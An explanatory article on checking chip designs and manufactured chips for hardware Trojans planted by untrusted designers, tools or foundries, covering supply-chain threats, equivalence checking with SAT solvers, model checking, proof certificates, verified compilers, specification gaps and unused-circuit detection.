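# Verifying chip designs and fabricated hardware from untrusted designers and manufacturers

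## What does it mean to check a chip whose makers are not trusted?

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, often billions of them, and the wiring between them. Almost no company makes one alone. The firm that sells a chip usually writes part of the design, buys other parts ready-made, and uses other companies' software to turn the design into a layout, the geometric pattern to be manufactured. A foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' layouts, then produces the silicon, and other firms package it and mount it on a circuit board. Checking a chip here means establishing that it does what its buyer asked for and nothing more, without relying on assurances from any of these firms.

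Manufacturers already test chips heavily, but they are looking for accidental defects. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) write in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot." An accidental defect can occur anywhere on a chip, and a good set of tests will cover most of the places. An attacker who knows or can guess the tests will tamper with the chip in a place they miss.

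The checker looks for hardware Trojans, which are deliberate, hidden changes to a circuit that serve an attacker. Most Trojans in the research literature have a trigger, the condition that activates them, and a payload, which is what they do once activated. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding Trojans in chip code, uses a common scheme that sorts payloads by whether they change what the circuit computes, leak information, put the chip out of service or make it perform worse. Some Trojans need no trigger and work from the moment the power comes on. In the collection of test circuits that Shakya and colleagues built for comparing detection methods, 11 are always on and 79 wait for a trigger.

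The test case throughout is an imaginary chip with an encryption block, which holds a secret key and uses it to scramble data. Somebody has altered the block so that it leaks the key when a 64-bit input equals a secret value that only the attacker knows. On every other input it encrypts correctly. The match is the trigger, and the release of the key is the payload. A 64-bit input has 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and a trillion random tries would have about a one in 18 million chance of hitting the right one. Researchers also study Trojans with even rarer triggers. An Ethernet controller in Shakya and colleagues' collection contains one with an activation probability of about 6 × 10^-23, roughly 800 times lower than the chance of guessing a 64-bit value in a single random try.

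### From specification to circuit board

A chip starts as a specification, which states what the circuit must do. Engineers use it to write register-transfer level (RTL) code, in a language such as Verilog, describing the registers that store the circuit's bits and the logic between them. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, follows the design through every form it takes and treats each contact with an outside party, or with an outside party's tools, as a vulnerability. These contacts begin early, when designers buy blocks from other vendors. According to Shakya and colleagues, most of these blocks arrive encrypted or as finished geometry, so the buyer can use them but cannot read them.

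Electronic design automation (EDA) software carries out the next two steps. Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each hold one or a few gates. Placement and routing then gives every cell a position and every connection a path. The result is the layout, a file of geometric shapes, usually in GDSII format. Engineers also add circuitry unrelated to the chip's main function, such as scan chains, which let a tester read the chip's internal state. Some chip companies do all this themselves, while others hand the RTL or the netlist to an external design house.

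The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils that define each layer, and then uses them to build many copies of the chip on a silicon wafer. An assembly firm cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and seals each one in a package. A board manufacturer solders the package to a circuit board alongside other parts.

Individuals can tamper with a chip along this route even if every company involved is honest. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker could be one foundry employee with access to the files, or an outsider who intercepts the layout on its way to the foundry. In Bunnie Studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang adds couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers to the list. A buyer can also order a product, tamper with it and return it to the seller,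 who passes it on to the next customer.

| Form of the chip | Who could alter it | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Anyone who drafts or edits the requirements | Nothing earlier, only what the buyer wanted |
| RTL | Designers, vendors of bought-in blocks, code-generating software | Specification |
| Netlist | Design house, synthesis software | RTL |
| Layout | Design house, placement and routing software, anyone who handles the file in transit | Netlist |
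| Masks | Mask maker, foundry staff | Layout |
| Wafer | Foundry | Layout |
| Package | Assembly firm, which could substitute another die | Layout, or a die that has already passed |
| Circuit board | Board manufacturer, shippers, resellers | Board design and parts list |

A chip design is stored in files at every stage down to the layout, and a computer can compare one file with another. For instance, equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically on every input. The masks and the chips made from them are physical objects, so a checker has to measure them and compare the measurements with a golden reference, a design or chip known to be good.

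Each comparison checks only one form of the design against the one before it. If the key leak enters in the RTL, the tools carry it into the netlist and the layout and the foundry prints it, so every comparison passes. This helps explain the rule of thumb in *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) that the earlier a Trojan enters the design, the wider its effect and the cheaper the attack. Attackers can target the specification too. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of threats to custom chips. Its 18 categories of compromise include design requirements, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

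### Whom the buyer distrusts

The comparisons that matter depend on who might be cheating. Shakya and colleagues list seven combinations of trusted and untrusted parties because they count the vendor of bought-in blocks, the chip developer and the foundry separately. Counting the vendor and developer together as "the designer" reduces the seven combinations to three.

If the designer is untrusted and the factory is honest, the factory will build exactly what the layout file contains, including any Trojan. Inspecting the chip under a microscope would reveal nothing wrong with the key-leaking block, because the silicon matches the flawed design. Verifiers therefore need to compare the RTL with the specification, by proof or by reading the code. Design software is also suspect in this case. Shakya and colleagues put a compromised tool in the same category as a rogue employee of the design house.

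The situation is reversed when a trusted design goes to an untrusted factory. The leak is now only in the silicon, so even a flawless proof about the RTL would not reveal it. The buyer's great advantage is a layout that can serve as a golden reference, but the chip that comes back from the foundry is, in the words of *T-TER* (2019), "a literal black box". Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, note that manufacturing tests often run at the foundry, where an attacker can read the test patterns and design a Trojan that evades all of them.

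Opinions differ on how hard it is for the factory to carry out an attack. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates the designer as more dangerous than the manufacturer. On its scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator (who joins the bought-in blocks to the rest) and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer the score drops to 8, and without the designer to 6. These scores are the analysts' judgement and only rank the threats. The analysts reason that a designer knows which inputs almost never occur, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) gives some support to this by identifying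 the hardest part of the manufacturer's attack as finding empty space and running a wire from there to a security-critical connection.

Two findings weaken the argument from extra hardware. Shakya and colleagues found plenty of unused space in an ordinary layout. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small processor that needed no unused space, because they swapped standard cells for similar-looking ones. They concede that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom, which could alter the chemistry of single transistors, so they study only an attacker who swaps cells. Any claim to have caught an untrusted factory tampering with a chip depends on a similar limit on what the factory is assumed to do.

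A buyer who trusts neither the designer nor the foundry needs both kinds of check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with hardware that one side of an agreement has designed and the other must rely on, says that the chip must match its claimed design and that the claimed design must be free of backdoors. Passing both checks separately may still not be enough if the designer and foundry work together, because the designer can supply the knowledge of the circuit that the foundry lacks. Anyone who buys a standard chip off the shelf faces the same problem, usually without even a layout to compare the chip against.

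*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It proposes layers of checks, with the most effort going to the chips whose subversion would do the most harm, and verification by neutral outside bodies. The US military already scales its effort to the potential harm. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of assurance, based on the national impact if a system fails or an enemy subverts it, and on how critical the component is to that system.

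### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if the suspects don't control the reference, tools or instruments it depends on. The reference is the easiest to overlook. If an untrusted design house supplies both the chip and the layout to compare it with, a perfect match shows only that the house was consistent. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* therefore treats getting a trustworthy "blueprint" as a separate problem from analyzing the chip.

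Software can undermine a check in two places. A compromised synthesis tool could insert the key leak while it translates the RTL, and a compromised equivalence checker could then report that the RTL and netlist are equivalent. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines how an attacker might get into such tools through the libraries they are built on. It cites an industry count that found open-source components in more than 90% of codebases in the hardware and semiconductor sector. The paper derives 717 possible attacks, rates 60 as highly feasible, and carries out three on a chain of open-source design tools. The 717 are combinations from a classification scheme, so they are little guide to how often such attacks happen. The three working attacks are better evidence of the risk, and they are reason enough for a checker not to treat rerunning the designer's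 own software as an independent check.

The instruments used to check a chip raise the same difficulty, which can't be fully eliminated. Huang observes in an essay for Bunnie Studios that a verification tool only moves the trust problem, because somebody then has to verify the tool. His remedy is hardware so simple that its user can inspect it with a bright light and a cheap microscope. That works for a keyboard, but a large processor is too complex to inspect this way. A checker can at least get tools from suppliers with no connection to the chip's makers, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both the chip and the tools. Some methods also produce evidence, called a certificate, which a small, simple program can check without trusting whoever produced it. Only that program then needs scrutiny.

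### Why a chip is harder to check than a program

Users can check a copy of a program with a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if one character of the file changes. Experts can review the program once and publish its hash, and millions of users can then confirm within seconds that their copies are the same, bit for bit. Huang points out that there is no "hardware hash function". Even two untampered chips from one wafer differ slightly in speed and power use, an effect known as process variation, so a measured difference does not prove tampering, and the effects of a small Trojan can be lost among these differences.

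The most revealing way to examine a chip destroys it. A laboratory strips the chip layer by layer and photographs each layer in a scanning electron microscope (SEM), the usual instrument for imaging transistors and wiring. Chips that go into service can't be examined this way, so checkers examine a sample instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes security processors that rival states could both rely on, suggests sending chips to testing facilities at random and inspecting a small random sample more closely. If the sample is a fraction *p* of all chips and *n* chips are bad, the chance of drawing at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When one chip in a thousand is sampled, that chance is 63% if the batch contains 1,000 bad chips but only 1% if it contains ten, and an attacker interested in a single ministry or laboratory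 may need no more than ten. Sampling a bad chip also helps only if the examination can recognise that it is bad.

The buyer also faces a gap between checking a chip and using it. A computer can hash a program immediately before running it, but a chip is inspected in one place and used in another, often under different management. Whoever handles the chip in between can swap it. *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (Huang, 2020) describes this gap with the software term "time of check, time of use". The gap also weakens software checks, because hardware computes the hashes, and a malicious chip could report the expected hash for a different program.

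Finally, finding tampering in a chip does not mean that it can be fixed. A software company that finds a backdoor can send out an update, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that, after deployment, nobody can patch malicious bought-in blocks, changes to the doping of transistors (the impurities that set how they conduct) or dies swapped in the package. The owner of the key-leaking chip could change the key on learning of the Trojan, but the new key would sit in the same block, and the same trigger could leak it.

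## How can a proof show that a circuit matches its specification?

The encryption block has 2^64 possible inputs, too many to test one by one. Equivalence checking covers all of them by turning the comparison of two circuits into a logic problem. Its basic form, combinational equivalence checking, handles circuits without memory, whose outputs depend only on their current inputs.

The software joins a trusted reference and a suspect version into one larger circuit, called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and each output of the reference goes into an XOR gate with the matching output of the suspect version. An XOR gate produces a 1 only when its two inputs differ, so a 1 from any of these gates means that the circuits don't match. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds miters from many kinds of design file.

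A SAT solver can then check whether any input produces that 1. This program takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. If the solver finds values, they give an input on which the two circuits behave differently. If it proves that there are none, the circuits are equivalent on every input.

### A worked example

Here are two ways to build an XOR gate out of simpler gates:

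- Circuit A: (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)
- Circuit B: (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

The software first translates every gate into clauses, short conditions that must all hold. In *Formal Equivalence Checking*, a set of university lectures, Feng and Abraham (2021) translate an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *g* into three clauses: (NOT *a* OR NOT *b* OR *g*), (*a* OR NOT *g*) and (*b* OR NOT *g*). The first forces *g* to be 1 when both inputs are 1, and the other two force *g* to be 0 when either input is 0. A final clause requires the miter's output to be 1.

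The solver now searches for values that satisfy all the clauses. If A is 1 and B is 0, exactly one of *a* and *b* must be 1 because A is 1. But then (*a* OR *b*) is 1 and (*a* AND *b*) is 0, which makes B equal to 1, a contradiction. If A is 0 and B is 1, at least one input must be 1, but not both, because B is 1. This makes A equal to 1, another contradiction. The outputs can't differ in any other way, so the circuits are equivalent. If circuit B were a plain OR gate instead, the solver would find the input *a* = *b* = 1, where A gives 0 and the OR gate gives 1.

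With two inputs, a four-row table would have worked as well. Reasoning has the advantage on larger circuits, because each deduction can rule out an enormous number of inputs at once. Modern solvers also turn every contradiction into a new clause, so they don't run into the same one again.

Even so, a chain of deductions from one end of a large circuit to the other can take too long. Sweeping can shorten the work, and *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes it as the most common method in current checkers. The software simulates both circuits on some inputs and notes which pairs of internal wires carried the same values. Starting near the inputs, the solver then tries to prove each pair equal, and the software merges the pairs that pass, which can leave little to prove at the outputs.

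### Why a solver can find the 64-bit trigger

Suppose the RTL of the encryption block is clean, but a compromised synthesis tool has put the key leak into the netlist. Simulating both on a trillion random inputs would almost certainly show no difference. A solver can instead assume that their outputs differ and work backwards. The outputs can differ only if the payload is active, so the trigger wire must carry a 1. That wire comes from AND gates that combine 64 comparisons, one for each bit of the input. An AND gate produces a 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so every comparison must succeed. Each comparison fixes one bit, so the solver can deduce the attacker's secret value in 64 short steps.

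A real solver isn't told which wire is the trigger, so its search is less direct. Sweeping helps because the software can merge the parts of the two blocks that the attacker left alone, leaving mostly the Trojan unmatched. Scale is not much of an obstacle. According to *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (2026), a paper on generating test inputs for chips, today's solvers handle industrial formulas with millions of clauses. It also describes solver-based methods as more robust on rare targets than methods that follow gradients.

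An attacker could make the search harder by having the trigger compare a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored value. The solver would then have to reverse the hash to find the input, which cryptographic hashes are designed to make infeasible. But the solver couldn't prove the circuits equivalent either, because they aren't. The check would time out, and a buyer who treats a timeout as a failure would still reject the chip.

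### Circuits with memory

Nearly every useful chip has registers, so its output depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current input. If the two designs have the same registers, the checker can pair them up and compare only the logic between them. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) explains how this works for its own tool. The proof starts from any state in which the paired registers hold equal values, and shows that the outputs agree and that the registers are still equal one clock cycle later. If the paired registers also start out equal, then the registers and outputs match in every clock cycle.

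Optimisation often destroys the pairing. In retiming, for example, synthesis software moves registers across gates to make a circuit faster or smaller. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) gives the example of two registers, *a* and *b*, that feed an AND gate. Retiming can replace them with a single register *c* placed after the gate. Register *c* has no partner in the original design, but it always equals *a* AND *b*. A statement like this is an inductive invariant if it holds at the start and also holds in the next clock cycle whenever it holds in the current one. If the outputs agree in every state where the invariant holds, the designs are equivalent.

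Finding the invariant is the hard part. Seufert and Scholl point out that confirming a retiming invariant is coNP-complete, like combinational equivalence checking, while sequential equivalence in general is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. The underlying difficulty is state explosion, in which every extra register bit doubles the number of states the circuit could be in. A circuit with 300 register bits already has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

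When engineers can't get a full proof, they often use a bounded one, which covers only a fixed number of clock cycles after a reset. A bounded proof is useful for catching ordinary bugs, but relying on it against an attacker is dangerous. If a Trojan waited until the thousandth cycle to leak a key, an eight-cycle check would miss it. The tool in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* runs an eight-cycle check when its main argument fails or a register has no match in the other version of the design, but it doesn't count the result as a proof. The Trojan's cycle counter would be made of unmatched registers, so the tool would miss the leak but would not certify the chip.

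Model checking uses the same methods but doesn't need a second circuit. The verifier writes a property, for instance that the key never appears on a certain output, and the model checker tries to prove that it holds in every state the circuit can reach. Sequential equivalence checking is the special case in which the property is that the miter's output stays at 0. rIC3 is one of the strongest model checkers. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* that it can also verify industrial RTL through an open-source front end.

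A regular competition gives some idea of what these programs can do. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that rIC3 won the main gate-level track by solving 274 of 330 problems, with up to an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory for each. Across the two gate-level tracks, there were 86 problems out of 594 that no entrant solved. The organisers had removed problems that all entrants solved within ten seconds, so the failure rate on everyday problems is probably lower. Problems in the previous edition included properties of open-source processor cores. Model checking can therefore handle much more than toy circuits, but these results are for single properties of selected designs and don't show that it could verify a whole large commercial processor at once.

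### Multipliers and specifications written as software

The specification of an arithmetic block is often a C or C++ program. C-to-RTL checkers compare this program with the RTL. This is harder than comparing RTL with a netlist, because the program and the RTL may share almost no internal structure. The program also has no clock, while the hardware may take several cycles to produce a result.

Multipliers have long been hard to verify formally. Raia, Rigano and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Study on Formal Equivalence Verification Between a C/C++ Model*, checked three signal-processing blocks at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Within a few weeks they found bugs that earlier simulation had missed. But one block, which multiplies and adds 32-bit numbers, was too hard to verify directly. The team replaced its floating-point units with simplified models, cut the numbers to 8 and 16 bits, and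 split the proof by type of operation. This gave them a complete proof of the block's control logic.

That is a sensible compromise for finding design errors. It is much less reassuring about Trojans, because a trigger activated by one particular 32-bit number may have no counterpart in an 8-bit version of the circuit. The proof also doesn't cover anything hidden inside the multiplier that the team replaced. A buyer should ask whether a proof covers the circuit that will go to the factory or a smaller one.

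Splitting the proof into steps is safer than shrinking the circuit. *Automating Datapath Verification and Bug Correction via Equality Saturation* reports that inconclusive checks are very common in practice. At Intel, Morini, Coward and colleagues built software that generates a series of intermediate designs between the specification and the implementation, each slightly different from the last. If each design is equivalent to the next, the implementation is equivalent to the specification. On one multiplier, a commercial checker had given no answer after 24 hours, but with the intermediate designs the whole job took about a quarter of a second.

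In *Formal that "Floats" High*, Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025) split a floating-point adder into two stages and compared each with a reference written in RTL. They found real faults in the adder, such as choosing the wrong operand when two exponents were equal. The checks also detected all eight faults they deliberately inserted, but these imitated common design mistakes and none had a rare trigger.

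Algebra offers another way around the multiplier problem. It uses arithmetic with only 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. AND becomes multiplication, NOT *x* becomes 1 + *x*, and *x* OR *y* becomes *x* + *y* + *xy*. A variable multiplied by itself is unchanged. Circuit A from the worked example simplifies to *a* + *b*, and so does circuit B, because the *ab* terms cancel in pairs. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0, which proves them equal without any search. Any other remainder points to a bug or a Trojan. *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation* (Guo, Dutta and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of this method for the special multipliers used in cryptography, which verified multipliers of up to 163 bits within a few hours.

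C-to-RTL checkers still handle designs of modest size. Zhu and colleagues proved that two different sorting methods, one in C++ and one in hardware, agree on every list of eight 8-bit numbers. They also compared a neural-network operation, written in PyTorch, with a netlist. The operation multiplied two vectors of two numbers each, and the tool found a real mismatch when they widened the output from 8 to 32 bits. Checks of RTL against a netlist can handle much larger designs, and chip companies routinely require them before a design can move on. When a design is too large to check whole, Feng and Abraham advise checking its blocks separately, then checking the top level without looking inside those blocks.

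### Checking the tools' output at every step

These comparisons can be linked. If the C model matches the RTL, the RTL matches the netlist and the netlist matches the layout, then the layout matches the C model. The design tools that translate each version into the next don't need to be trustworthy, because the comparisons check each result. A compromised synthesis program can still insert a key leak, but the next comparison will expose it. Computer scientists call this approach translation validation.

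According to Zhu and colleagues, the usual tools are Synopsys Formality and Cadence Conformal for comparing RTL with netlists, and the same two companies' C-to-RTL checkers for comparing C with RTL. Both companies also sell synthesis software, so a buyer who suspects one company's tools should use a checker from another. Open-source checkers such as ABC and Yosys EQY also let anyone inspect their code.

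The last comparison uses layout-versus-schematic (LVS) software, which reads the shapes in the layout file, works out which of them form transistors and wires, and compares the resulting network with the netlist. It looks for a one-to-one match between parts and connections, so unlike the earlier comparisons, it doesn't have to reason about inputs. But the netlist lists gates, not transistors, so LVS relies on the standard-cell library for the contents of each gate. Feng and Abraham note that the library's developers certify that each cell does what its description says. A buyer who distrusts the developers needs to check the cells separately. Some tools do this by working out a cell's logic from its transistors.

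The chain also has gaps that engineers create for good reasons:

- **Scan chains.** Synthesis adds these test circuits to the netlist, and the RTL has nothing to compare them with. Engineers therefore tell the checker to assume that test mode is off. Feng and Abraham warn that this can leave a hole in verification. Guo and colleagues describe a formal proof that a scan chain can leak secret data, so the hole matters for an encryption block.
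- **Constraints.** If an engineer declares that an input is always 1, the checker ignores everything the circuit does when it is 0. A false constraint can hide a Trojan.
- **Closed blocks.** The checker examines the wires into and out of a bought-in block that it can't read, but not the block itself. Feng and Abraham see no alternative to trusting such blocks.

An independent reviewer therefore has to read the settings of a check as well as its verdict. The reviewer also has to confirm that the links share the same assumptions, because a proof about the chip with test mode off cannot support a claim about the chip with test mode on. Every link still depends on the specification at the top, which may allow malicious behaviour.

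Some buyers receive only a netlist, with no RTL. *RTLREX* (2026) presents a system that uses a language model to help reconstruct readable RTL from the gates. The system then tries to prove that the RTL is equivalent to the netlist, and reports "unknown" where it can't. If the proof is sound, the language model's mistakes won't mislead the buyer. The buyer still has to read the RTL and recognise any leak in it.

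### Bugs in the checkers

All of this assumes that the checkers work. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues (2024) tested the three major commercial C-to-RTL checkers with random programs. Such a test requires knowing the right answer, and deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent would take another checker. Their tool, Equifuzz, therefore generates small programs with no inputs, each of which can produce only one value. It compiles and runs each program to find that value, writes a trivial circuit that outputs it, and has the checker compare the two. Any verdict other than "equivalent" suggests a bug.

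This procedure finds checkers that reject equivalent designs, an error that wastes time but is safe. The researchers also looked for the dangerous error, in which a checker accepts designs that differ. When a checker wrongly rejected a program, it also reported the incorrect value it had computed for the program's output. The researchers built hardware that output this value and ran the check again. If the checker then reported "equivalent", it had accepted an incorrect design.

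Over nine months, the researchers found 16 bugs, with some in each of the three checkers. Nine were of the dangerous kind, and the vendors had confirmed seven of those by publication. In one case, a short program converted the number 1 to floating-point format, and the checker accepted hardware that output the integer 1 instead, even though the two have quite different bit patterns. Once the researchers had stripped the failing programs down, each still contained a combination of two or three operations, and no bug came from a single language feature.

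Pardalos and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such a bug to get malicious code past a check. They did not build such an attack, and their test programs were far simpler than a real chip design. But a checker that gives the wrong result for a program of a few lines could also do so for a larger design that contains those lines. A designer with access to the same commercial checker could search for such a bug in private before delivering the RTL.

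### Certificates

A buyer does not need to trust a solver that supplies evidence for its answer. When a solver finds that two circuits differ, the evidence is an input on which their outputs differ, and anyone can check it by simulating both circuits. For circuits with memory, the evidence is a list of inputs, one for each clock cycle. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) compares such a list to a test vector that a simulator can replay.

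Showing that no such input exists takes more work. In DRAT, the standard format for SAT solvers, a proof is a list of clauses that the solver derived. A small program checks that adding each clause could not have made a solvable formula unsolvable. The list ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, so the original formula had no solution either. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes solvers specialised for miters that log their reasoning this way. The main SAT competition has required certificates for almost a decade, and a single invalid one disqualifies a solver from the main track.

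For model checking, the natural certificate is an inductive invariant. Finding one may take hours, but checking it only requires confirming that it holds at the start, that each clock cycle preserves it and that it implies the property. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general format, in which the model checker supplies a second circuit that is easier to verify. Five SAT queries and one quick structural test then establish that the second circuit is safe and that this makes the original safe too. Certificates were typically about 1.7 times the size of the original circuit, and checking all the answers from the model checker rIC3 added only 34% to its running time.

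The competition results also show why certificates are useful. According to Preiner and colleagues, 9 of the 992 gate-level proofs and 23 of the 833 counterexamples submitted in 2025 were incorrect. An incorrect certificate doesn't always mean the answer was wrong. But according to the results page of HWMCC (2024), the previous edition, one medal-winning program gave inconsistent answers on some problems.

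Any method can produce the certificate, because only the checker has to be trusted. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), neural networks propose the proofs, and a separate step checks them. On 194 standard problems, the method compared well with leading academic and commercial tools. The vendor of a design can also produce the proof. Guo and colleagues describe proof-carrying hardware, in which the vendor does the hard work of proving agreed security properties of the RTL, and the customer only has to check the proof delivered with it.

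Equivalence checking has been slower to adopt certificates. Seufert and Scholl know of no dedicated equivalence checker besides their own that produces certificates for circuits with memory. Existing tools chain many internal steps, and nobody has worked out how to combine the evidence from all of them. Their program produces a single invariant for the whole comparison, even when retiming and other optimisations have rearranged the registers. It clearly outperformed rIC3 on their set of public benchmark designs and was competitive with ABC, which gives no certificate.

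A certificate shows that the solver handled its formula correctly, but not that the formula correctly described the two designs. In the examples that Pardalos and colleagues published, the checkers misinterpreted the C++ code or compared it incorrectly, and a flawless DRAT proof would not have exposed that. Comparing the designs with two checkers whose translators were written separately would help, because both would have to make the same mistake for it to go unnoticed.

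### Compilers with a proof of correctness

Researchers can also deal with the translation problem by proving the translator correct once, for every design it will ever process. They do this in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Pardalos and colleagues point to Vericert, which translates C into Verilog, and Lutsig, which translates Verilog into a netlist. Each comes with a proof that its output behaves like its input. Pardalos and colleagues are exploring the same approach for equivalence checkers, which others had tried only for very simple circuits without memory.

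Newer projects verify individual designs inside a proof assistant. In *Granite* (2026), engineers write the hardware in the assistant's own language, prove theorems about it and then convert it to SystemVerilog. Because the original code describes exactly what happens in each clock cycle, an ordinary equivalence checker can compare it with other RTL one cycle at a time and largely avoid state explosion. *Rtl2lean* (2026) instead translates existing SystemVerilog into Lean, a widely used proof assistant. It produced 403 machine-checked theorems about six designs, with a language model suggesting some intermediate steps. Lean checks the theorems about the translated model, so they apply to the original RTL only if the translation was faithful.

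*CktFormalizer* (2026) turns descriptions in ordinary language into circuits, combining Lean proofs with equivalence checks of the RTL. The paper acknowledges that the system has no end-to-end proof that its compiler is correct and doesn't check the resulting gates. A Lean proof also can't establish that the formal specification captured what the user asked for.

Even a fully verified compiler protects only the person who runs it. A buyer can't reliably tell from a netlist which program produced it, and an untrusted design house could run Lutsig, edit the resulting netlist and deliver the edited version. The buyer would have to recompile the RTL independently or use an equivalence checker to compare the delivered netlist with the RTL.

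## What malicious logic can pass a check against the specification?

A chain of equivalence proofs can show that a layout matches its specification, but a Trojan passes every proof if the specification doesn't rule it out. Engineers normally check that a design does everything it should. *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) examines whether the design also does something it shouldn't.

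### Gaps in the specification

Sometimes the buyer has no usable specification. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013) note in *VeriTrust* that a formal comparison with a trusted high-level model could in theory expose a Trojan, but that such a model may not exist. The vendor of a purchased block might supply only an English data sheet, which an equivalence checker can't use. The encryption block is one of the easier cases, because the common ciphers are public standards from which a buyer can write a reference model.

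A buyer without a model can still run the block and observe its behavior. Pintur (2025), in *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, tried this on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user can reconfigure, by feeding in random inputs and measuring power use. Power use changed clearly when a Trojan activated, but random inputs were an impractical way to activate a Trojan with a rare trigger.

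Even a detailed specification leaves a lot undefined. Fern argues that nobody could state the correct value of every signal in every clock cycle on a chip with billions of transistors. Designers also leave values open on purpose. When no block is reading a bus (a set of shared wires), the data on it doesn't matter, so a designer can mark its value as "don't care" in the RTL. The synthesis software then picks whichever value makes the circuit smaller, and an equivalence checker accepts any choice.

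An attacker can hide a Trojan using only that freedom. Fern gives examples in bus systems, communication controllers and encryption blocks that change only undefined values. These Trojans never violate the specification, and they don't need a rare trigger to stay hidden. Designers could replace every undefined value with a fixed one, but this would make the circuit somewhat larger. Fern also classifies undefined behaviour as dangerous if it could leak information, and uses solvers to test that behaviour for Trojans.

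Interfaces have similar gaps. Suppose a block accepts 8-bit commands and its specification defines 40 of the 256 possible values. A proof that those 40 work correctly doesn't cover the other 216, and one of those could copy the key to a test port. To prevent this, the specification would also have to define what the block does on every other command, such as returning an error and changing nothing.

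A chip can leak secrets even when every specified output is correct. The definition of a processor's instruction set covers what each instruction does to registers and memory, but usually not how long it takes. Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits these unspecified differences in timing. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts working on that guess. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results but leaves the data it fetched in a small, fast memory called a cache. An attacker can then infer secrets by measuring which later reads are quick. A processor with this flaw would still pass a check against its instruction set. There is no sign that anybody planted the flaw, but a malicious designer could build in a similar one deliberately. Leaks through power use are even harder to rule out this way, because the RTL doesn't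 describe power.

### Searching for circuitry that seems to do nothing

A checker without a reference can look for signs of a Trojan in the design itself. Most Trojans stay dormant during testing because the tests would otherwise expose them, so the checker can start with circuitry that the tests don't exercise.

The simplest approach is code coverage, which records which lines of RTL ran during the tests. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-line circuit that defeats it. The circuit has two control bits and outputs a malicious value only when both are 1. Tests of the other three settings run every line without producing the malicious value.

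Their own method, unused circuit identification (UCI), lists every pair of signals in which one feeds the other, directly or through other logic. It then runs the design's normal tests and removes a pair as soon as its two values differ. If a pair remains, a plain wire could replace the logic between its two signals without changing any test result. In the three-line circuit, the tests eliminate seven of the eight pairs. The remaining pair is the legitimate input and the output, with the malicious logic between them.

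The same thing happens with the key leak. Encryption usually takes several clock cycles, so suppose that a register *t* records whether the input matched the attacker's secret value. Let *n* be a correctly encrypted bit and *k* a bit of the key. The output bit *f* is then:

*f* = (*n* AND NOT *t*) OR (*k* AND *t*)

In testing, *t* is always 0, so *f* always equals *n*, and UCI flags everything between them.

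Hicks and colleagues built UCI into a system called BlueChip, which replaces the suspicious logic with a wire. Because some of that logic may be legitimate, BlueChip also adds a circuit that detects when the removed part would have acted, and software carries out the instruction instead. On a Leon3 processor, BlueChip stopped all three attacks they had built. The processor recovered fully from two, but on the third it kept calling the software and made no progress. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that UCI can miss a Trojan that affects only outputs the tests don't check. Fern's Trojans also act on such outputs.

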